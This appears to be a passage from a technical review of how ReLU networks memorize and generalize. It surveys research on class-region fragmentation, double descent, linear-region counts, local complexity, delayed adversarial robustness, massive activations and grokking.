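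Mouton and colleagues prefer an explanation based on smoothness. A function whose output swings up and down between training examples will cross the boundary many times. Somepalli and colleagues had already compared the patches near the interpolation threshold to the ripples that appear when a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump. Mouton and colleagues cite Matteo Gamba and others, who found that the output function is most nonlinear at this threshold and becomes smoother in larger networks. They also cite evidence that untrained ReLU networks tend to be smooth, which fits the low fragmentation at the start of training. They do not identify what in the weights produces the swings.

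Li and colleagues offer part of an answer for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no added constants and a single output. Suppose we move along a straight line between two training inputs a and b. Each unit can switch on or off at most once along the way, and a unit that is off at both ends stays off throughout. If A(a) units are on at one end and A(b) at the other, the output along the line has at most A(a) + A(b) bends, and so at most A(a) + A(b) + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the boundary once. This gives

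patches ≤ A(a) + A(b) + 2.

The next step limits the number of active units by the sharpness of the training error, meaning how steeply the error curves as the weights change. Researchers have observed that training often settles where sharpness is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, the size of each training step. Li and colleagues assume this behaviour and prove that the average number of patches between training inputs is at most proportional to

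n / (r²η),

where n is the number of training examples and r is a lower bound on the length of an input vector.

A higher learning rate therefore lowers the limit on the number of patches, and higher learning rates did produce fewer patches in the experiments. The limit is loose for large data sets because it grows with n. Li and colleagues point out that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, where the points lie in a row with alternating labels, as in Telgarsky's example.

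### Disputes about the peak

The fragmentation peak appears when researchers plot complexity against width, and several recent papers question what such plots mean. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models, and that double descent is not expected under common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every label. Somepalli and colleagues had to corrupt labels and train for 4,000 passes through the data to produce a clear peak. The fragmentation peak may be just as uncommon in networks that people use.

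In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but did not test neural networks. In the original tree experiment, researchers grew a single tree to its full size, then added parameters by averaging more trees. Error began its second descent exactly where the method changed, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak by switching earlier. When they replaced the raw parameter count with an estimate of how many parameters each model effectively used on new data, the double descent curves returned to the traditional U shape.

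Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this estimate is implicitly tied to the generalization error, so it could never have shown a double descent. They propose a measure based on the angle between the features of two inputs:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle).

If every input has the same features, the angles are all zero and so is the complexity. If the features of different inputs are at right angles, the model can set its output for each one independently, and the complexity is 1. For a neural network, the features of an input are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. These derivatives change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average over all the training steps, with steps that reduced the error more counting for more.

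Models with fixed features still showed double descent when error was plotted against the new measure. In neural networks on CIFAR photographs, error had a second descent when plotted against the number of hidden units but not against the new measure, because complexity eventually fell as the networks grew.

Allerbo and Schön distinguish the complexity of a model, which limits the functions it could produce, from the complexity of the function it has learned. Fragmentation is a property of the learned function, and it also falls in sufficiently wide networks. Their results therefore support the idea that bigger networks can learn simpler functions, but don't show that complexity peaks exactly at the threshold.

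According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can rigorously derive the peak in error for linear regression and random-feature models, but not for nonlinear deep networks.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, asked whether the peak in test loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, comes from a network's width or from the particular network that training finds. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomized. Individual networks had the usual peak, but it was absent when they averaged the predictions of many networks sampled with added noise and a preference for small weights.

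With completely random labels and k = 14, individual networks had an average loss of 8.66, while their averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30, the same as giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The sampling method accounts for some of this difference, because the averaged networks did not come from ordinary training. Averaging ordinary networks also helped when 20% of the labels were noisy, where averaging at least 32 networks removed the rise in error between k = 8 and k = 10, but with completely random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove the rise in loss from k = 10 to k = 14.

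These results fit the earlier finding that two networks near the threshold classify much of a slice differently. Many of the patches seem to arise by chance in a single training run. Two networks trained to memorize the same wrong labels can have these patches in different places, so a patch in a layer's activation space need not correspond to any training example the network has stored.

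## Counting linear regions while networks memorize

Fragmentation depends only on where the predicted class changes. The number of linear regions also depends on what the network computes between those changes, so counting regions might detect memorization that doesn't alter the predicted classes. A network that has to store many unrelated labels needs a function with many bends, and therefore many linear regions. In experiments, though, the count depends mostly on how many units the network has.

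### Activation regions and linear regions

For any input, each ReLU unit is either on (positive output) or off (zero output). The input's activation pattern lists the state of every unit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, define an activation region as the set of all inputs that share one pattern, excluding inputs that put any unit exactly at its threshold. Each region is convex, and within it the network computes a single linear function plus a constant, because each unit either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero.

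Linear regions are defined by the network's output alone. They are the connected pieces of the input space that remain after removing every point where the slope of the output jumps. They need not be convex.

The slope can change only where a unit switches on or off, so a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, but it can have fewer. For example, the two units in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) switch at x = 0, which makes two activation regions, but the function equals x everywhere, so it has one linear region. Regions also merge when a whole layer is off, because the output then stays constant whatever the earlier units do. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, two activation regions have different slopes if each has at least one unit on in every layer, so the two counts are usually close.

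In small or hand-built networks, the number of linear regions can depend heavily on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use and gave an example of a network with six hidden units that has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The count is seven if every activation pattern is a region, including two that occur only along a ray in the plane, and three if a region is a connected area with the same linear function. They also proved that exact counting is intractable in general under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Experimenters therefore count regions along lines, on planes or in very small networks.

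### Why the maximum is out of reach

Depth allows an enormous number of regions. Each fold in the tent-map network doubled the number of straight pieces, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove a general ceiling of this kind. If the layers have n₁, n₂, ..., n_L units, a straight line through input space crosses at most

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ... (n_L + 1)

linear pieces, because each unit can switch at most once on every piece that the earlier layers produce. For three layers of 32 units, that is 33³ = 35,937.

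Networks with random starting weights fall far short of this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick, proves that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. For three layers of 32 units, the expected number is about 96.

Hanin and Rolnick extend this to any number of input dimensions. For a network with N units and n input coordinates, with N at least n, they prove that in any sufficiently large cube

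average number of activation regions / volume of the cube ≤ (TN)ⁿ / n!

The number of layers does not appear in the formula. T is a constant that stays small when the slopes of the units' inputs are not too large on average and the distribution of the biases (the constants that set the units' thresholds) is not too concentrated around any value. The weights can be correlated, so the theorem can apply to trained networks, but nothing guarantees that T stays small during training. The theorem excludes convolutional networks, which share weights between units, though Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

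The average is so low because a unit rarely switches many times as the input moves along a line. A unit in a deep layer receives a signal that rises and falls along the line, and it switches whenever the signal crosses its threshold. Many crossings occur only if the signal makes large swings, which require steep slopes, or small swings that all happen to span the threshold.

The tent-map network A meets this requirement by design. The first two folds send the signal from 0 to 1 and back twice, and one unit in the third layer has its threshold at 0.5, so that unit switches four times. Random weights are very unlikely to be coordinated like this.

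Such coordination is also hard to learn through training. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal layers to fit one-dimensional functions made of a known number of straight pieces. Their ceiling on the number of pieces allows eight pieces with only three units, but the smallest network that learned such a function had 150. None of their networks, which had up to 192 units, learned the functions with 24 or 32 pieces.

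Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, avoided the problem by restricting the weights. They built networks four units wide from a chain of lopsided tent maps and trained the positions of the peaks instead of the weights. Every choice of peaks gives 2ᵈ regions at depth d, so this phase of training can't lose any. When approximating convex curves, the networks had errors orders of magnitude smaller than randomly initialized networks of the same size. Networks can therefore use exponentially many regions to reduce error, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

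### A baseline for comparing layers

If the number of units largely determines the number of regions, a slice through a deeper layer should show fewer regions simply because fewer units remain to cut it. We can estimate this effect by counting how many pieces m straight lines cut a plane into.

On a planar slice, each unit of a network with one hidden layer switches along a straight line. With random weights, no two of these lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The kth line crosses the k − 1 lines already there, which divide it into k segments, and each segment splits one region in two. The total is

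1 + (1 + 2 + ... + m) = 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

Three lines make 7 regions, and 60 lines make 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831.

In a deeper network, the lines of later units bend wherever they meet the line of an earlier unit. Hanin and Rolnick argue that in wide networks with random weights, each unit still adds about the same number of regions on average, whichever layer it is in. A network with three layers of 20 units should therefore have about as many regions as one with a single layer of 60. In the three-layer network, 40 units divide a slice through the activation space after the first layer, and 20 divide a slice taken after the second.

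| Location of the slice | Units left to cut it | Regions on a plane | Regions on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 60 | 1,831 | 61 |
| After the first layer | 40 | 821 | 41 |
| After the second layer | 20 | 211 | 21 |
| After the third layer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a plane, the count falls almost ninefold between the input and the second hidden layer of a network that has learned nothing. Anyone comparing layers has to correct for this fall before attributing the rest to the features. The correction depends on the slice, since on a line the count falls only threefold over the same layers.

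This baseline is rough because the formula counts regions over the whole infinite plane, while experimenters usually examine a small part of it. The number of regions in that part depends on the biases. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same positive factor scales the whole pattern of regions by that factor and leaves the total unchanged, so a window of fixed size contains fewer regions when the factor is greater than one. Activations after a ReLU are also never negative, so a slice through real activations lies off to one side of the origin, where the lines may be sparser. It would be safer to give the remaining network random weights, count again on the same slice, and use that count as the baseline.

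### Counts during training

Hanin and Rolnick tested whether training moves the count from this starting level. They trained fully connected networks of several shapes, including three layers of 20 units, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They counted the regions on the infinite plane through the origin (an all-zero image) and two random training images, averaging over five planes per network and ten training runs. The counts started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 units. They changed little over 20 passes through the data, dipping slightly and then recovering.

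Ordinary digit recognition may not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick next replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones. The network had three layers of 32 units, and they counted regions in 40 training runs along 100 lines, each through the origin and a training image. The predicted count for random weights is about 96 regions per line. Networks with more random labels to memorize ended up with only slightly more regions, and the count stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value at every noise level.

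For a harder test, they scattered random points in a plane, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained a network of the same size for 2,000 passes. Here N²/2 is 4,608. The count again rose during training, and rose further when there was more to memorize, until the task became too hard and the network essentially failed to learn. Neither changing the learning rate nor starting from larger or smaller weights produced a much larger count.

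The MNIST comparison gives the diagnostic claim weak support at best. Memorization changes the region count, but much less than adding units does.

More recent measurements make the relationship look less regular. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with random points, again using networks with three layers of 32 units, but trained them for up to 50,000 passes. They counted every region in the square containing the data and averaged the counts over five runs.

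| Random points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

With 500 points, the count nearly quadrupled. Beyond that, adding more random labels reduced the count, and with 10,000 points almost all the regions disappeared. The networks given 10,000 points also failed to form a useful decision boundary, so their low count of 41 reflects a failure to memorize. Someone who saw only the count might conclude that the networks had found a simple pattern.

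The collapse depends partly on how the network is trained. After 10,000 passes over 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions with the standard setup and 962 with a different optimizer. Hanin and Rolnick had found a small increase in the number of regions with 5,000 points in a network of the same shape.

The number of linear regions also grows when there is little to memorize. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, trained networks on 200 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, a standard exercise with an obvious pattern. In a network with four skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, the count rose from 5,658 after 100 passes to 21,263 after 5,000. Without the connections, it rose from 3,796 to 7,026. The first increase is proportionally about as large as the biggest that Qi and colleagues found with random labels.

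These exact counts come from small networks with two or three inputs. Wei and colleagues drew regions for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but only in two-dimensional views. In those views, the regions of convolutional networks looked more regular than those of fully connected networks, and often resembled a grid. Both 2026 papers identify the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to going further. All of these teams studied regions in input space, so their results apply to hidden layers only by analogy.

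### Regions that barely differ

A count treats every border alike, whether the slope changes drastically there or hardly at all. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, argue that this makes it a poor measure of complexity in large networks, where many neighbouring regions may compute almost the same function. They compared it with a measure they call absolute deviation. For two inputs x₀ and x₁, it is the area between the network's actual output f along the line joining them and a straight line between the two end values:

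deviation = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ ∫ |f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀)) − (1 − t)f(x₀) − t·f(x₁)| dt,

with t running from 0 to 1. They compute this for each class score and combine the results into one number.

The triple tent map, for example, has eight linear regions on the interval from 0 to 1 and a deviation of 1/2. Dividing its output by 100 reduces the deviation to 1/200 but leaves all eight regions in place. However, deviation measures only how far the output strays from a straight line, not how many class regions the function creates in the input space. A single tent map also has a deviation of 1/2, although it crosses the level 1/2 only twice and the triple map crosses it eight times.

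Gamba and colleagues measured both quantities in two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG8, a plain convolutional network with eight layers. They measured along 1,024 closed paths, each linking slightly shifted copies of a training image, to stay close to real data. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomized, from none to all. Each network had fitted all its training labels.

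On nearly every path, the deviation was higher in networks trained with noisy labels than in those trained on clean ones. Noisy labels raised the region count on 78% to 100% of paths in ResNet-18, depending on the amount of noise, but on practically none in VGG8. If memorization raises the count in one network and lowers it in another, the count alone can't reveal memorization. Count and deviation were only weakly correlated across paths, with rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.27.

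Deviation was not perfect either. It failed to separate 40% from 60% noise in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet-18.

The region count and the deviation also behaved differently when Gamba and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 with 20% of the labels wrong. The region count rose steadily with width, as expected if it mainly reflects the number of units. The deviation peaked at the interpolation threshold, where class regions are also most fragmented, and then fell, meaning that the functions in neighbouring regions became more alike as the networks grew wider.

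### Smooth functions that memorize

A follow-up study, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022), gives reason to doubt that a measure of nonlinearity could succeed where the region count fails, with high values marking memorization and low values marking structure. The researchers measured how sharply the training loss changes moving away from a training image. They removed progressively more fine detail from each image to create a series of nearby images, then averaged the slope and curvature of the loss along the series.

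They trained networks with four convolutional stages on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong, for 4,000 epochs. The sharpness peaked near the interpolation threshold, and the peak was higher around mislabelled images than around correctly labelled ones. The widest networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout a sizeable neighbourhood of the mislabelled image, and the loss there was nearly flat. This is the opposite of a common account of harmless memorization, in which the network's output spikes at each wrong label and returns to the right answer close by.

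The team also tested whether this smoothness helps on new images. They corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Wide networks were smooth around both clean and corrupted examples. As the networks grew, the error on new images went through a second descent for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones.

The clearest case came from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with every label randomized. Sharpness around their training images still peaked near the threshold and fell as the networks grew wider. A wide network can therefore be smooth around its training examples even when it has learned random labels.

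## Linear regions near training examples and late gains in robustness

A total region count gives a region far from any data the same weight as one around a training image. Stargalla and colleagues also proved that even approximating the total is intractable in general for networks with two or more hidden layers. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk avoid both problems in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) by counting only the unit boundaries that pass close to a chosen example. This local count rises while a network fits its training data and falls much later, at about the time the network starts to resist adversarial examples. If the rise came from memorized features and the fall from structured ones, local density would help tell the two apart, which total counts failed to do.

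### Counting the boundaries around one example

Humayun and colleagues call their measure local complexity. For an example x, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose P random directions v₁, ..., v_P at right angles to one another, and step a distance r from x both ways along each. This gives a frame of 2P points, x ± r·v₁, ..., x ± r·v_P.
2. Feed the frame into the first layer and record the sign of each unit's weighted sum at every point, before the ReLU.
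3. Count the units whose sign differs between points. The on/off boundary of such a unit cuts through the frame.
4. Apply the ReLU, use the resulting 2P activations as the frame for the next layer, and count again.
5. Add the counts for all the layers and average over many examples.

They usually used P = 25, r = 0.005 and about 1,000 examples.

Suppose a unit has weights (1, −1) and no bias, and the example is (0.3, 0.2), so the unit's sum is 0.1. With steps of r = 0.2 along the axes, the sums at the four frame points are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. The unit counts because these sums differ in sign. With r = 0.05, the sums are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which are all positive, so the unit doesn't count.

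In general, a step along v changes the sum by r(w · v), so a first-layer unit counts exactly when

|w · x + b| < r · max |w · vₚ|.

In a high-dimensional space, a few random directions are unlikely to point along w. For a 784-pixel digit and 25 directions, a boundary typically has to lie within about a tenth of r before the frame detects it. The count can therefore miss boundaries within distance r, but it is still useful for comparing networks or training steps.

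Rescaling hidden units distorts curvature and region density inside a network but does not change local complexity, because every weighted sum keeps its sign. This holds only if the frame starts in input space. If a frame of fixed radius were built directly in a hidden layer, rescaling would distort local complexity too. To measure only the layers after a given cut, one can start the frame at the input and add up the counts for those layers.

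### Three phases of training

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity in fully connected networks on MNIST, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained a small GPT-style language model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works.

The count typically fell at first, though not in networks that started with unusually large weights. It then rose around both training and test examples, generally until the network had fitted its training data. Finally it fell again, long after test accuracy had levelled off.

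Throughout training, Humayun and colleagues attacked test examples with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the loss while keeping the change to each coordinate within a limit. The limits ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the attack took 10 steps, or 100 on MNIST. In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer and 1,000 training digits, accuracy on attacked images began to climb after about 10,000 training steps, roughly when the second fall began. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also began to improve after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. They call this delayed robustness, and they also saw it with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

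Exact maps made with SplineCam showed that the region boundaries that left the neighbourhood of the data had gathered along the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. The count around random points also fell, so the boundaries had not simply scattered. Late in the training of one MNIST network, two windows near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 linear regions, while two windows of the same size farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273.

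This arrangement suits a classifier, whose scores can stay nearly linear around each example and change abruptly between classes. It also means the function becomes simpler near the data while the linear regions along the decision boundary become denser, so whether the network looks simple or complex depends on where one measures it.

### What random labels change

Humayun and colleagues trained fully connected networks on between 1,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits with random labels to vary how much the networks had to memorize. Using more digits lengthened the rise and delayed the second fall, whereas with correct labels, using more digits made the second fall come earlier.

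The need to memorize therefore delays region migration, as the diagnostic claim would suggest, but networks trained on random labels still went through it. A low count of linear regions around the training examples at the end of training could mean that a network has learned a pattern, or that it has trained long enough for the count to fall around examples whose labels it memorized. This agrees with the earlier finding that wide networks can be smooth around examples with random labels.

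In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of linear regions rose sharply around training digits but not around test digits. A gap remained through the second fall, and it was clear in the shallow layers but negligible in the deeper ones. Humayun and colleagues suggest that such a gap could help an attacker work out which examples a network had trained on. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, however, the two counts were almost indistinguishable throughout training, even though those networks also fitted their training images.

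Design choices also changed the timing. Wider and deeper networks reached the second fall sooner, while strong weight decay tended to delay or remove it. Batch normalization had the largest effect. It subtracts the batch average from each unit's weighted sum, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. For given weights, subtracting the average puts the unit's boundary where its mean squared distance from the data is smallest, which works against migration.

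With batch normalization, the gain in robustness disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet with batch normalization, the count of linear regions kept rising and the regions showed no sign of migrating. Humayun and colleagues note that almost all high-performing networks use batch normalization, so delayed robustness may be much less common in practice than in their experiments.

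### How far to trust the count

The frame reliably represents a small neighbourhood only at the first layer. Later layers bend the neighbourhood, but the method keeps only the corner points and fills in the space between them with straight edges. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large frames but remained small when r was at most 0.014.

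The frame size r can also affect the conclusion. In the shallowest MNIST network, the second fall was visible with a large frame but not with a small one. Humayun and colleagues used r = 0.0001 for ResNet-18 on Imagenette, fifty times smaller than their usual value, so raw counts from different networks are hard to compare. They checked the method's counts against exact region counts around 500 training digits at 20 points during training, and the two followed similar trends.

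No theory explains the timing either. It makes sense that a classifier concentrates its bends near the decision boundary, but Humayun and colleagues say it is unclear why this happens so late in training. They used only one optimizer, Adam.

### A few very large activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attribute the second fall to a few activations that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first noticed these "massive activations" in language models, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers, with values of about 15,000 in a ResNet-18.

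The explanation starts from the distance between a layer's input x and a unit's on/off boundary:

distance = |w · x + b| / |w|.

For w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the point (0.1, 0.1) is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14 from the boundary. Raising only the first coordinate to 10 increases the distance to 10.1/√2 ≈ 7.14. A single large coordinate can increase the distance to many units' boundaries at once, as long as those units all have nonzero weight on it. A unit with w = (0, 1) has zero weight on the first coordinate, so its boundary would still be 0.1 away.

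Fahradyan and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Suppose coordinate k is so large that the other coordinates together have length less than η|xₖ|, for some η between 0 and 1. Suppose also that each unit's weight on that coordinate, wₖ, is larger in size than η times the length of its other weights, w₋ₖ. Then x is more than δ from every boundary in the layer if, for every unit,

|xₖ| > (δ|w| + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η|w₋ₖ|).

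For the unit with w = (1, 1), taking η = 0.5 and δ = 1 gives a threshold of √2/0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The result extends to a whole network if every layer has a skip connection, because each ReLU layer can then only add zero or more to the large coordinate, so the coordinate never shrinks. However, the required starting value can grow exponentially with depth, and the guarantee doesn't cover attention or normalization. In a trained network without skip connections, the large activations appeared in the first layer and then faded.

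To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero in three trained networks: a small vision transformer, a GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M, a language model trained on a large text collection. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured accuracy without an attack and the share of predictions, right or wrong, that stayed the same under attack.

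| Network | Activations zeroed | Local complexity | Predictions unchanged under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | None | 47.55 | 39.84% | 71.88% |
| Vision transformer | 4 largest | 61.97 | 21.88% | 59.38% |
| Vision transformer | 4 random | 47.20 | 38.75% | 71.72% |
| GPT | None | 11.65 | 59.38% | 63.48% |
| GPT | 4 largest | 43.09 | 1.95% | 25.98% |
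| GPT | 4 random | 11.62 | 57.30% | 63.67% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 2,483.28 | 6.64% | 41.21% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 3,255.83 | 0.98% | 21.09% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 2,517.70 | 6.05% | 40.55% |

The large activations clearly help to keep the count low, most of all in the GPT model. The evidence that low density makes the predictions robust is weaker. Zeroing the largest activations also reduced the GPT model's accuracy by more than half, and a badly damaged network's predictions may be easy to change for many reasons. Zeroing random activations was a mild control because they were far smaller to begin with. Moving the same large activations by an equally large amount in another direction would be a stronger test.

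These results make it harder to treat low density as a sign of structured features. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that massive activations in language models are often nearly the same for every input and act like a constant added to the network. Such a constant can push all the data away from the unit boundaries without carrying information about any particular input. The remaining activations could still contain structured or unstructured features.

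In a fully connected MNIST network with skip connections, however, the positions of the large activations were the same within a digit class but differed between classes, which makes them look more like structured features. Either arrangement could produce a low count, so distinguishing them requires looking at the activations themselves.

### Theory linking density, rank and robustness

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a version of local complexity that they can analyse mathematically. They add a little random noise to each unit's threshold and ask how much boundary, on average, passes through a tiny ball around a data point, relative to the ball's volume. The answer is approximately

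local complexity ≈ sum over units of the average of |∇z(x)| · ρ(z(x)).

Here z(x) is the unit's weighted input before the threshold, ∇z(x) is its slope with respect to the network's input x, and ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold. The average is over the data and the noise, and a unit counts only where it can affect the output. A unit therefore contributes most when z(x) is close to the threshold and changes quickly with x. Because the noise has a fixed size, rescaling a unit can change this version of the measure, though it doesn't change the count of signs.

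The first main result concerns local rank, the number of independent directions in which a layer's weighted inputs can move when the network's input changes slightly. Patel and Montúfar prove that

local complexity ≤ K · sum over layers of √(local rank),

where K depends on the input dimension, the noise and the steepest slope of any unit. If the layers respond to only a few directions, few boundaries can lie near the data, provided K doesn't grow. In a network that learned a map between two sets of random Gaussian data, the two quantities dropped together late in training. On other data sets, local rank followed a more complicated course.

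The second result links density to robustness through the average slope of the output. When the slope is small, it takes a larger change in the input to move the scores. Apart from some correction terms that are often small,

average slope ≤ constant · C · local complexity,

where C is the steepest slope of the remaining network after any layer. On 1,000 MNIST digits, average slope and local complexity both fell late in training as robustness rose. But C also changes during training, and Patel and Montúfar caution that the bound may not fully explain the relationship.

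They also prove bounds that tie local complexity to the size of the weights, and in their experiments stronger weight decay usually gave lower density. Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay tends to delay or remove the second fall. Both results can hold because strong weight decay also lowers the peak before that fall.

A layer can be low-dimensional without being structured. For example, a layer that gives the same output for every input has learned nothing, yet its local rank is zero and no later unit's boundary divides its data.

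Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, studied self-supervised networks, which run this risk in practice. These networks learn without labels, for instance by giving similar outputs to two altered copies of the same image, and some methods can collapse to a constant output. They counted regions on a plane through three MNIST digits. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy. The self-supervised method SimCLR had 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy, and another, BYOL, had 3,730 and 68%. They report that their region measurements can reveal a collapse early. A low region count can therefore occur with good features, mediocre ones or none at all.

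### GrokAlign: the direction of the slope

*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) explains late robustness by the direction of the network's slopes instead of the density of its regions. It uses the Jacobian, a table in which each row gives the slopes of one class's score with respect to every input coordinate. A network is Jacobian-aligned at an example x if every row is a multiple of x.

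To see why this helps, suppose that near x every class score is a multiple of u · x for a single direction u, with no constant added. The ranking of the classes can change only when u · x changes sign. The distance from x to the nearest point where u · x is zero is |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and x. Alignment makes θ zero, which makes this distance as large as possible. At 60 degrees, the distance is half as large. Walker and colleagues prove that alignment is optimal for Jacobians with only one independent direction, which training tends to approach.

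They also prove that a network that minimizes its training loss while keeping its Jacobians below a fixed size will be aligned, again with no added constant. This led to GrokAlign, a training penalty on the size of the Jacobian. In convolutional networks trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, robustness to AutoAttack improved with the penalty, but with weight decay alone it declined as training continued. Long training therefore does not always produce delayed robustness, contrary to the title of the 2024 paper.

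In an MNIST set-up designed to produce grokking, the penalty cut the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of about 7.6 with one loss function and 1.7 with another. In a transformer that learned modular addition, it sped up grokking only when the researchers froze the parts of the network that represent the numbers. Walker and colleagues suggest that the penalty steers the transformer away from the algorithm it normally learns and towards solutions that treat the task as classification.

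Alignment is no better than density at separating memorized from structured features. The theorem about minimizing the loss holds for any labels, so a network that fitted random labels under the same limit would also be aligned. An aligned network compares inputs near a training example with a template of that example, and the template could support either kind of feature.

Because computing full Jacobians requires a lot of computation, Walker and colleagues track the sum of each Jacobian's rows, which they call the centroid. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) develops this into a test of whether a network that has already fitted its training data is still changing its features. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) defines centroids for any sequence of layers, so researchers could compute them in a hidden layer's activation space for the layers that follow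 it.

### The linear mapping number

An older measure, the linear mapping number, is taken from inside a hidden layer and provides some of the best support for the diagnostic claim. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) introduced it in *Grokking as Compression* to extend region counting to smooth units, which have no linear regions. It estimates how many separate linear functions would be needed to cover a set of data points.

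For each pair of activations aᵢ and aⱼ, they feed 21 evenly spaced points on the line between them into the remaining network. They measure how linearly each output changes using r², the squared correlation between the output and the position on the line. The average r² over all outputs, Lᵢⱼ, is 1 if every output changes at a constant rate and 0 if every output rises and falls in a symmetric hump.

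The values for all pairs form a square matrix. Liu and colleagues take the sizes of its eigenvalues, scale them to add up to one, and call the results p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

linear mapping number = 2^(−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ).

If the data fall into c equal groups, with L = 1 within groups and L = 0 between them, the linear mapping number is exactly c. For two points with L = 0.5, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the linear mapping number is about 1.75. Like fragmentation, it doesn't change when hidden units are rescaled, but the straight lines used to compute it may pass through activations that no input can produce.

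Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on three tasks known to produce grokking: addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and comparing two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit (XOR). They measured the linear mapping number from the first hidden layer to the output. In all three tasks, it fell steadily after the network had fitted its training data and before it had fully generalized. During this period, the test loss was nearly linearly related to the linear mapping number, but not to the size of the weights.

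This is close to a fair test of the diagnostic claim because it compares the same layer of the same network before and after generalization. But on modular addition, where Liu and colleagues measured every layer, only the first hidden layer showed the change. The values at the input embeddings and second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorization. The function was also close to linear before training.

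In the XOR task, the number rose again after the network had generalized, and then fell. It turned at values close to 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct methods, one with three cases for each of the five digits and one with four. If so, complexity can rise without the network returning to memorization.

### What the delay depends on

Several papers from 2026 question whether the delay in grokking reveals a general stage in learning. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the held-out data. Splitting the same data differently between the two sets reliably prevented the late improvement, with no change to the network, the optimizer or the amount of training data. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that writing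 a network's first weight matrix as a product of two full-rank matrices shortened the delay seven- to eightfold. The product can represent the same functions as the original matrix, so the delay depends on how the weights change during training as well as on what the network has to learn.

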